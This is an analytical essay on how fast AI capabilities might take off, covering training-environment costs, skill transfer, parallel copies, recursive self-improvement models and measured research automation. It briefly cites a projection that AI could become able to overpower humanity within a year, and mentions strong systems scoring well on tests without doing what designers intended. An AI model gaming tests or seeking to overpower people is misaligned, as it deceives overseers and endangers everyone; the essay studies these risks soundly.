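The computing estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run, and that a developer uses each task in five runs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and the post argues that developers should pay more for them, so they have a financial interest in the figure. But the steps are easy to check, and anyone who assumes a lower token price can scale the result down.

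These prices give an illustrative budget for the 10,000 skills in the earlier example. Suppose one skill needs a $20,000 clone and 50 tasks at $1,000 each, plus $2,400 of computing per task. That skill would cost $190,000, and 10,000 like it would cost about $2 billion. A demanding skill might need ten replicas at $300,000 each and 750 tasks at $20,000 each, which comes to nearly $20 million with computing at the same rate. If every skill were this demanding, the total would be about $200 billion.

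Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2026. The low budget is about a tenth of that, so a single company could afford it. The high budget is ten times the projection, and would need either several years of spending by the whole industry or a large fall in prices.

Actual spending has been closer to the low budget. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for programming and computer use, and projected that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. In September 2025, however, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

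How long the work takes depends on the number of teams as well as the budget. If a team needs three months per skill, 2,500 teams working in parallel could add 10,000 skills in a year. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 firms selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. If 35 firms each ran ten teams, adding 10,000 skills would take them about seven years. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that experts are fairly easy to find, and that the main obstacle to growth is supervising them and checking their work. A gradualist can reasonably expect this obstacle to slow the addition of skills for as long as people do the checking.

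Environments may also become more expensive as models improve. According to Inc. Russia, the head of Halluminate, a nine-person firm that builds simulations of financial work, says environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep advancing the best models. At that rate, complexity would grow eight- to sixteenfold in two years. If costs rose in proportion, a $200,000 skill would then cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million. Halluminate has a financial interest in the claim because it sells complex environments, but the claim is consistent with how training works, since a model learns nothing from tasks it has mastered.

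### Whether one skill makes the next cheaper

The budget assumes that every skill costs the same, but training on one skill often improves others. This effect, called *transfer*, could matter more than any price in the table. Suppose the first skill costs $20 million and each doubling of the number of skills makes the next one 20% cheaper. The *n*th skill then costs $20 million × *n*^(−0.32). The last of the 10,000 costs about $1 million, and all of them together cost about $15 billion instead of $200 billion. If each doubling instead makes the next skill 20% more expensive, because the easy skills come first, the total is about $1.8 trillion. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that the total depends heavily on whether skills get cheaper or more expensive as they accumulate.

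AI companies are betting on strong transfer. Patel says they hope practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and work on open-ended problems for weeks. He considers this an open question.

Evidence for transfer between similar tasks is fairly good. Chae and colleagues found that agents trained on cloned websites also improved on websites they had not seen, and benefited from more practice environments. So someone who wants a model to handle 10,000 websites doesn't need to build 10,000 clones. But all these tasks involve websites, so the result doesn't show that the practice would help with, say, drafting contracts.

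Training seems to transfer less well to different kinds of work. The head of one firm that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to produce but improve other abilities less than some other kinds of training do. A researcher advised building collections of tasks that require some of the same skills, which makes sense if transfer depends on what the tasks share.

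Test results that Snorkel AI listed in November 2026 also vary widely by type of work. The best models solved 66% of the tasks in a test of command-line software engineering, while the best scores were 46% on a test of legal work, 25% on one of financial work and 16% on one of building financial models in spreadsheets. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps don't measure how much skill transfers from one type of work to another. Still, years of intensive training on programming have not made models equally reliable at everything else people do on a computer.

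Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short texts and then uses it on long ones. This made Patel suspect that transfer has limits. If skill on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, he reasons, practice on office tasks is unlikely to teach a model to build a business. The evidence is thin, as Patel half admits, because Amodei was explaining one technical problem, which the developer might solve by training on longer texts.

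The many-skills picture allows a good deal of transfer within clusters of related skills. If there are many such clusters, developers must put in the full effort to add the first skill in each cluster, but much less to add the rest.

### Learning once for every copy

Every copy of a model starts with the same skills, so a developer can spread the cost of training a skill over all the copies. If a skill costs $20 million to train and a million copies use it, the training costs $20 per copy.

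Sharing a learned skill across many copies makes up for very inefficient learning. Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training a millionth as efficiently as people do. Taken literally, this means a model needs a million times as much practice as a person to learn a skill. But if a million copies then use the skill, the practice per copy is no more than one person would have needed. The copies can also practise in parallel. Kourabi and Patel report that the Kimi team at Moonshot, a Chinese developer, can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

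In principle, copies could also pool what they learn after release. Patel describes one method, *on-policy self-distillation*. A copy works on a project for a week and builds up a long record of what it has seen, which helps it make better decisions than a fresh copy would. The developer then trains the fresh copy to make the same predictions without the record, so that the useful lessons end up in the weights. The method doesn't need a grader for each task, although someone still has to judge whether the week's work was worth learning from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that a developer could send out specialised copies to do jobs, then combine what they learn into a central model in batches.

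Models mostly don't learn like this yet. One difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Another is that ordinary updates need a lot of data. The programming tool Cursor does update one of its models from use, but that model learns only which suggested edits people accept. It learns this same narrow thing from over 400 million requests a day. Researchers disagree about how soon this will change. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought one widely praised method from Google probably just made models forget a little less. In August 2026 Patel still knew of no model that learned different things for different users in this way.

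Even if copies can pool what they learn, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns from deploying more of them. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that all the others had missed.

A simple calculation supports him. If a situation comes up on average once in 100 working weeks, a thousand copies are almost certain to meet it within a week. If it comes up once in 100,000 weeks, they have about a 1% chance, while a million copies are almost certain to meet it. Going from a thousand copies to a million therefore adds mostly rare lessons. But the common lessons would arrive quickly, because a thousand copies would gain about twenty years of working experience in a week. Diminishing returns limit what later copies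 add, but that is a weak reason to expect slow learning overall.

### The objection from skill-by-skill training

Patel and Millidge see this procedure as a sign that something is missing from the models. People don't need a separate training phase for every program they might use. Patel argued in December 2025 that if models were close to learning as people do, AI companies would have no reason to pay for them to practice using web browsers and spreadsheets, because they would soon learn this at work. Millidge compares the current approach to the *expert systems* of earlier decades, for which people wrote out specialists' knowledge as rules. Developers now pay specialists for examples instead. He takes the large number of examples they need as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, and he moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later as a result.

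Even if every copy of a model could learn a skill separately, teaching it once would be cheaper. A company might sensibly train a model on spreadsheets in advance for the same reason that schools teach everyone to read. So the fact that companies buy environments is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. The amount of practice models need is better evidence, and it does show that they learn much less efficiently than people.

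Patel accepts the reply for common tools such as browsers. His stronger point is that most jobs also depend on knowledge that no shared training run covers. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily learn this. Patel agrees that it could, but her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and tomorrow she will have another small task like it. Nobody would build a training program for each one. Patel thinks every job involves many such judgements a day, so no fixed set of skills could automate even one job.

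If only one laboratory needs a skill, it can't share the cost of training with others. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers can train the company's o4-mini model on their own tasks for $100 per hour of computing. Fifty hours would cost $5,000, which is little for a task someone does every day for years but too much for one that comes up twice. The customer also has to supply the tasks and the grader, which may take longer than doing the work without the model.

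The most promising answer is that developers can train models to pick up local knowledge. A model that is good at reading a laboratory's old slides, asking its staff sensible questions and noticing its own mistakes might not need new weights for each task. Patel grants that models already learn efficiently within a session and that reinforcement learning has been improving this. Even if learning well takes hundreds of separate skills, as Hanson thinks, they would be a small addition to 10,000 others, and every copy of the model would have them. It is still uncertain whether models can learn enough this way, without lasting changes to their weights.

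If they can't, AI might gain thousands of shared skills quickly and still be unable to replace most workers. The takeoff would stay incomplete until someone found a better way for models to learn on the job. This is a serious reason to doubt that accumulating skills in training will be enough, but it bears more on when a takeoff will finish than on how fast AI will improve once the obstacle is gone. Patel himself thought in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take five to ten years. He also expected enormous effects from it, with billions of copies on servers merging everything they learn.

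## Automated research and parallel copies

Most of the work of adding a skill happens at a computer, and too few people can supervise and check it. If AI could do all this work as well as people do, a developer could add teams by running more copies of the AI.

AI can also help by making training more efficient. If it finds a way to train models with half as much computation, the same hardware can train about twice as many skills in a month. Neither kind of help requires a single large advance. If a thousand copies each add one skill worth 0.01% of total competence in a month, AI gains 10% that month, even though no copy has done anything that a team of people couldn't do.

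### How many copies a developer can run

Training a large model takes far more calculation than running it, so the hardware that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it. In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, Davidson worked out how many for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model:

1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations. If it lasted four months, or about ten million seconds, the hardware performed 3 × 10^18 operations a second.
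2. GPT-4 needed about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so the same hardware could produce about three million tokens a second.
3. At ten tokens a second per task, GPT-4 could work on about 300,000 tasks at once.

The hardware couldn't store 300,000 separate sets of weights, but one set can serve many tasks at the same time.

Davidson then assumed that each later generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. Training would take a hundred times as much calculation and generating each token ten times as much, so the number of parallel tasks would grow tenfold per generation, reaching about 30 million after two generations. He imagined that a model at that stage might match the average OpenAI researcher, with each token worth a tenth of a second of the researcher's thought. OpenAI's research workforce would then grow from hundreds to tens of millions.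 The company could also run a million copies at ten times human speed. Davidson thought AI might become able to overpower humanity less than a year later, without any break in continuous progress.

That was a projection from 2023, and companies now report much smaller numbers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 *agents* doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. (An agent is a copy of a model that does a job in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) This is a tenth of the number Davidson thought GPT-4's training hardware could run, and a thousandth of his figure for two generations later.

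The main reason may be the wait for human input rather than a shortage of hardware. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in a study by Anthropic of its own staff, agents' working hours overtook human working hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. More copies would add little to output while each one has to wait for instructions or approval.

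### When progress speeds itself up

A larger workforce speeds up research once, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement helps enough with the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how much is enough. The lead author works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and most of the others are academic economists.

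One way to track progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.

Their condition uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Here the output is the amount of efficiency that researchers add each month, and the input is the efficiency they have already reached. The input affects the output in two ways:

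- Past discoveries change how hard the next one is to find. Call this elasticity *s*. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first.
- More efficient training produces more capable models, which then help with research. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by *a*%, and 1% more capability raises the monthly improvement by *b*%, this route contributes *a* × *b*.

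The total elasticity is *s* + *a* × *b*. If it exceeds 1, acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning that the growth rate rises even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the monthly improvement divided by the efficiency already reached, so it rises when a 1% gain in efficiency raises the monthly improvement by more than 1%.

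If the total elasticity stays at some value *E*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. The times for ten doublings follow by addition:

| Total elasticity | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 75 years | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.5 | about 40 months | 3.3 months |

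Ten doublings make training about a thousand times as efficient. If each discovery improves efficiency by 1%, reaching that level takes about 700 discoveries in every case, so step size doesn't explain the differences in time.

The last column shows that the starting speed can matter as much as the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one month, progress slows from the beginning, but efficiency still grows about 36-fold in the first year. So a gradualist can't rule out a fast takeoff just by showing that acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

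These figures measure efficiency, not the number of skills. A thousandfold gain might let developers add thousands of skills, or far fewer if they lack good tasks and graders rather than computing power. Efficiency growth can even speed up while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve slowly. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant, and it would fall if AI improved one part of training while another part slowed the whole process.

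### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help researchers today for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They first estimate the return to research. Efficiency and research effort (the combined input of researchers and computing power) have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. They then estimate how much efficiency adds to capability. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount.

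Progress can accelerate without outside help only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%, compounded continuously.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers, and an influential one found that it made them less productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

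The 9% is more likely to be too high than too low as an average for the period. The authors think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's account of these risks, also refers to earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would come to only 2–4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' speed, because research needs computing power too.

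But the gain per point may have risen above that average recently. If productivity doubled over the last five of the 16 points, each of those points added about 14%, close to the threshold.

The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold growth a year, instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. However, effort may have grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible, but changing one input within the published range would reverse it.

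### If AI did all the research

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration concerns researchers who use current AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson had earlier asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research and development, with no added hardware. Their answer starts from a toy model.

In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the easy ideas are now gone, the second doubling might take six papers and the third 18. Two researchers would then need three months for the second doubling, and four would need 4.5 months for the third. Research slows down with each doubling, although the workforce keeps growing.

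Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, which require 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop it first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two.

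Eth and Davidson summarise this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration sustains itself when *r* is above 1, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Once AI does all the research, doubling software also doubles the research workforce, so only the return to research remains uncertain. If the AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, the total elasticity is 2 − 1/*r*. An *r* of two-thirds then corresponds to the 0.5 in the table, and an *r* of 2 corresponds to the 1.5.

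Earlier studies by Epoch AI give central estimates of *r* for several kinds of software:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because these studies leave out gains in what the models can do and some ways to improve models after the main training run. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

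Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the estimate by up to a factor of two, so the final range shows little more than that either outcome is possible. The return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume is exactly on the boundary. The two papers disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest, because one is about today's research and the other is about fully automated research.

Even if each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, progress might still be fast enough to worry about. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency might double in a month or two once AI does the research, compared with about every six months now, by their estimate. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times more efficient in 300 days. They consider this roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress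 from all sources, including new hardware, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research. If *r* is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Experiments and training runs

In his 2023 calculation, Davidson assumes that a developer uses all of its training hardware to run copies. But AI researchers also need hardware to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

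How much this limit matters depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments. If researchers account for a third of research costs, then under the formula economists most often use for partial substitution, research effort rises with the cube root of the number of researchers. A thousand times as many researchers produce only ten times as much effort. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the hardware is already fully used, extra researchers add nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

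Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers could work around the shortage of computing power. More efficient training reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could put more effort into each experiment, checking for bugs before it starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

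The reply about small experiments is the weakest, because some improvements only work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that for the main phase of training, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme hypothetical case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute at 100 and quality at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising quality to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until compute also increases.

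However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept buying larger computers. With fixed hardware, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale. Nobody has tested this on leading models, since developers have never had to stop adding hardware.

Computing power is also unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models earn money that AI developers can spend on more chips. This makes a fast takeoff more likely than calculations with fixed hardware suggest. However, local opposition has begun to slow data centre construction. It led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

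Training time is a separate problem. A large training run can take months, so even a much better algorithm might not quickly produce a better model. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a developer can cut the next run to a third of the length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. A two-month run would be followed by a 20-day run, and if each later run were a third as long as the one before, all the runs together, including the first, would take about three months.

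The calculation holds only if such gains keep coming, and a developer that shortens a run gives up some of the capability it could have gained. I expect long runs to delay acceleration more than prevent it.

 

Training time matters less when developers add skills than when they build a new model from scratch. They add most skills by training an existing model further, which takes much less time than the original training run, and they can prepare thousands of skills for the same round of training.

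### Duplicated ideas and research judgement

A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they may well try the same ideas. Economists have long assumed that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some researchers repeat one another's work. If discoveries rise with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as many discoveries. Eth and Davidson leave this effect out of their projections of progress after full automation.

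METR measured something similar with agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human labour on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but found almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars of spending. They seem to have used up the easy ideas. The agents' results come from a single run on one heavily studied problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. A more capable model might find ideas that these agents missed.

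The many-skills picture gives a reason to expect copies to duplicate less work when they add skills than when they all look for a faster way to train the same model, since in that case they are searching for the same few discoveries. If competence consists of thousands of separate skills, a developer can assign some copies to tax returns and others to circuit design, and neither group repeats the other's work.

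Copies still need someone to decide what is worth doing. Researchers call this judgement *taste*, and it includes choosing which problem to study and noticing when a promising result comes from a mistake. If people have to supply it, their time limits how fast research can go. Suppose judgement takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly. The researcher then becomes at most ten times as productive, however many copies are available.

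Something like this has already happened with programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But these decisions were about the next step in an existing project, which is easier than choosing the project. Leading models also outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues cite one outside study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both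 taste and execution when AI tried to carry out whole projects.

Judgement is therefore the limit that a gradualist can most easily defend at present. This limit may not last, because judgement could consist of skills that developers can train. Training them is difficult because a research direction may take months to prove good or bad, which makes it much harder to grade than a program.

### How much research AI does now

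Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that test scores may not reflect how much research AI has taken over. They propose also tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. Some companies have begun to publish figures from their own work.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

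*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

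A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings, but the 26% figure itself is hard to interpret. Claude rated its own contribution, and a company that sells Claude has an interest in a high figure. The figure also measures the share of tasks rather than the share of progress, so if the 26% is mostly routine engineering, people may still produce nearly all the important discoveries.

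An outside study published on 5 November 2026 comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR worked with Anthropic from August to October, interviewed staff, and had access to scores for unreleased models and data on computing power. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this share.

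If the 80% is right, AI use made progress about 70% faster. Individual employees have reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. These answers may be exaggerated, but one would expect a gap if experiments, human review and judgement limit the speed of the research as a whole.

The study shows that AI can speed up research considerably while people still direct it, but not that the acceleration has become self-sustaining. That would require progress to speed up with fixed staff and hardware, and leading AI companies have been adding both. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that the models' autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

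Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the study's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make the study harder to check. The company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

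The comparison period may also exaggerate the change, since METR thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. The estimate is based on an index of tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at other kinds of work.

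## Skills that need practice in the world

Faster AI research needn't speed up progress at everything else. A developer could automate its research, make training a thousand times as efficient, and still have a model that can't run a business or win a court case. AI would then gain research skills quickly and most other skills slowly, and takeoff as a whole could last many years. Someone can raise this objection and still accept everything in the previous section about copies and feedback. They can also appeal to the many-skills picture, because if skills are separate, getting better at one kind of work needn't help much with the rest.

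### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating *narrow capabilities*, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which matter across the economy. More efficient training can raise both, but only narrow capabilities speed up the search for further efficiency. Whether acceleration sustains itself therefore doesn't depend on broad capabilities.

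The growth rate of broad capabilities equals the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the *pass-through*, which is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%. When growth in efficiency speeds up, growth in broad capabilities does too, unless the pass-through falls quickly enough to offset it.

To work out how quickly the pass-through would have to fall, Cunningham and colleagues use a *superelasticity*, the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total elasticity from the previous section plus the superelasticity is above 1. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.5 and the superelasticity is −0.5. Each time efficiency quadruples, its growth rate doubles and the pass-through halves, so broad capabilities grow at a constant rate. In the earlier example with that total elasticity, efficiency rose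 about a thousandfold in 40 months. If broad capabilities were growing by 50% a year at the start, they would keep growing at that rate and rise less than fourfold over the same period.

The pass-through might fall if larger training runs alone made AI superhuman at improving algorithms, while a lack of data kept it from mastering other practical work. This is plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The paper's best guess for the superelasticity is still close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each doubling of training compute. But this guess relies on treating capability as a single number. The tests behind the index also mostly cover work that someone can mark quickly, so the index is weak evidence about the abilities in dispute.

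Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check, so it would affect the economy, though very unevenly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Others doubt that AI could become so much better at research than at other work. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a researcher's job requires acting independently, working with images as well as text, and staying coherent over long projects, so AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully automate research with a model that is useless elsewhere. But a human researcher with all these abilities would still need years of training to become a good trial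 lawyer, and the dispute is about how AI would get the equivalent of that training.

### The argument from practice

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, thinks AI would acquire these skills slowly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it gets to practise. He rejects the idea that models are accumulating a single general intelligence, partly because they are so uneven. His example is a model that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law and keeps losing at noughts and crosses. He also cites an account by Mechanize, which sells training environments, that each of its engineers spends about a week building an environment to fix one observed failure.

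He then argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Programming is an exception, because public code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text describes, comments on or gives advice about the work but doesn't record the steps. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win.

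Better *sample efficiency*, which means learning more from each example, doesn't solve this problem if there are no examples. Reed also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. He cites analyses that attribute much of the measured progress in training to better data rather than better algorithms.

Reed also thinks a developer can't simulate the missing practice. Automated researchers can't tell whether simulated practice has improved a skill unless they see real results. Some of the information they need doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether customers will pay for a new product until they have the chance to buy it, and a computer can't calculate the answer in advance. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets use knowledge that no central planner could collect.

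He concludes that most skills will arrive only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy. A data centre cut off from the economy would seem to approach superintelligence but would only be getting better at its own tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Something similar already happens in programming, where success is unusually easy to check. According to Reed, the people who maintain the programs would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test.

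Patel gives the clearest examples of skills that don't fit current training, including building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years to arrive. A developer can replay a programming problem, but can't rerun a campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. Conditions also change between attempts, so a strategy that won the last election may lose the next. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a Senate seat in Texas in 1948.

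Choosing a different goal doesn't remove the difficulty. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), considers how developers could measure progress beyond human level. Automatic tests give fast feedback, but strong systems find ways to score well without doing what the tests' designers wanted. Open-ended goals such as scientific progress are better measures of general ability, but they give so little feedback that evaluation is slow and progress is noisy.

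### Rounds of practice

The time that slow feedback adds to a takeoff depends on how many *rounds* of practice a skill needs. In each round, an AI tries a strategy, waits for the result and revises the strategy. Suppose AI lacks 8,000 skills of this kind, each needing three rounds of six months. Practising them one after another would take 12,000 years, but practising them all in parallel would take 18 months. The table adds two variations, and a column for what happens if there are enough real settings to practise only 1,000 skills at a time:

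| Practice each skill needs | One skill after another | All 8,000 in parallel | 1,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds of 1 month | 2,000 years | 3 months | 2 years |
| 3 rounds of 6 months | 12,000 years | 18 months | 12 years |
| 20 rounds of 6 months | 80,000 years | 10 years | 80 years |

The minimum time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. It would be the same for 80 skills as for 8,000, so the number of skills matters only when real settings are scarce. An AI can practise running companies only if owners let it run theirs, and it can practise in court only if clients and judges allow it. A developer would also have to organise the practice. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that research can lack ways to divide, coordinate and combine parallel work even when it has plenty of researchers. A developer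 could likewise struggle to combine the lessons from 8,000 kinds of practice into one model.

Some of these times are too long for a fast takeoff. If every skill needed 18 months of practice and none of it began before the takeoff, the takeoff couldn't finish within a year. But companies already use AI in real work, so some of the practice could happen beforehand. Skills also differ in how much practice they need. If 7,900 of them needed three rounds and the other 100 needed twenty, AI would have almost 99% of the skills after 18 months, and the rest would take another eight and a half years.

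More copies can reduce the number of rounds by trying many strategies at once, though they can't shorten a round. Suppose half of new shops survive their first two years, and a different way of choosing stock would raise this to 60%. One shopkeeper could work for a lifetime without noticing the difference. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 390 shops using each method to have a good chance of detecting it, but could run them all in a single two-year round. This partly answers Patel's point about unrepeatable tasks, because comparing many similar cases can show what worked on average even when nobody can replay any one of them. It works better for shops than for presidential elections, which are few and differ greatly.

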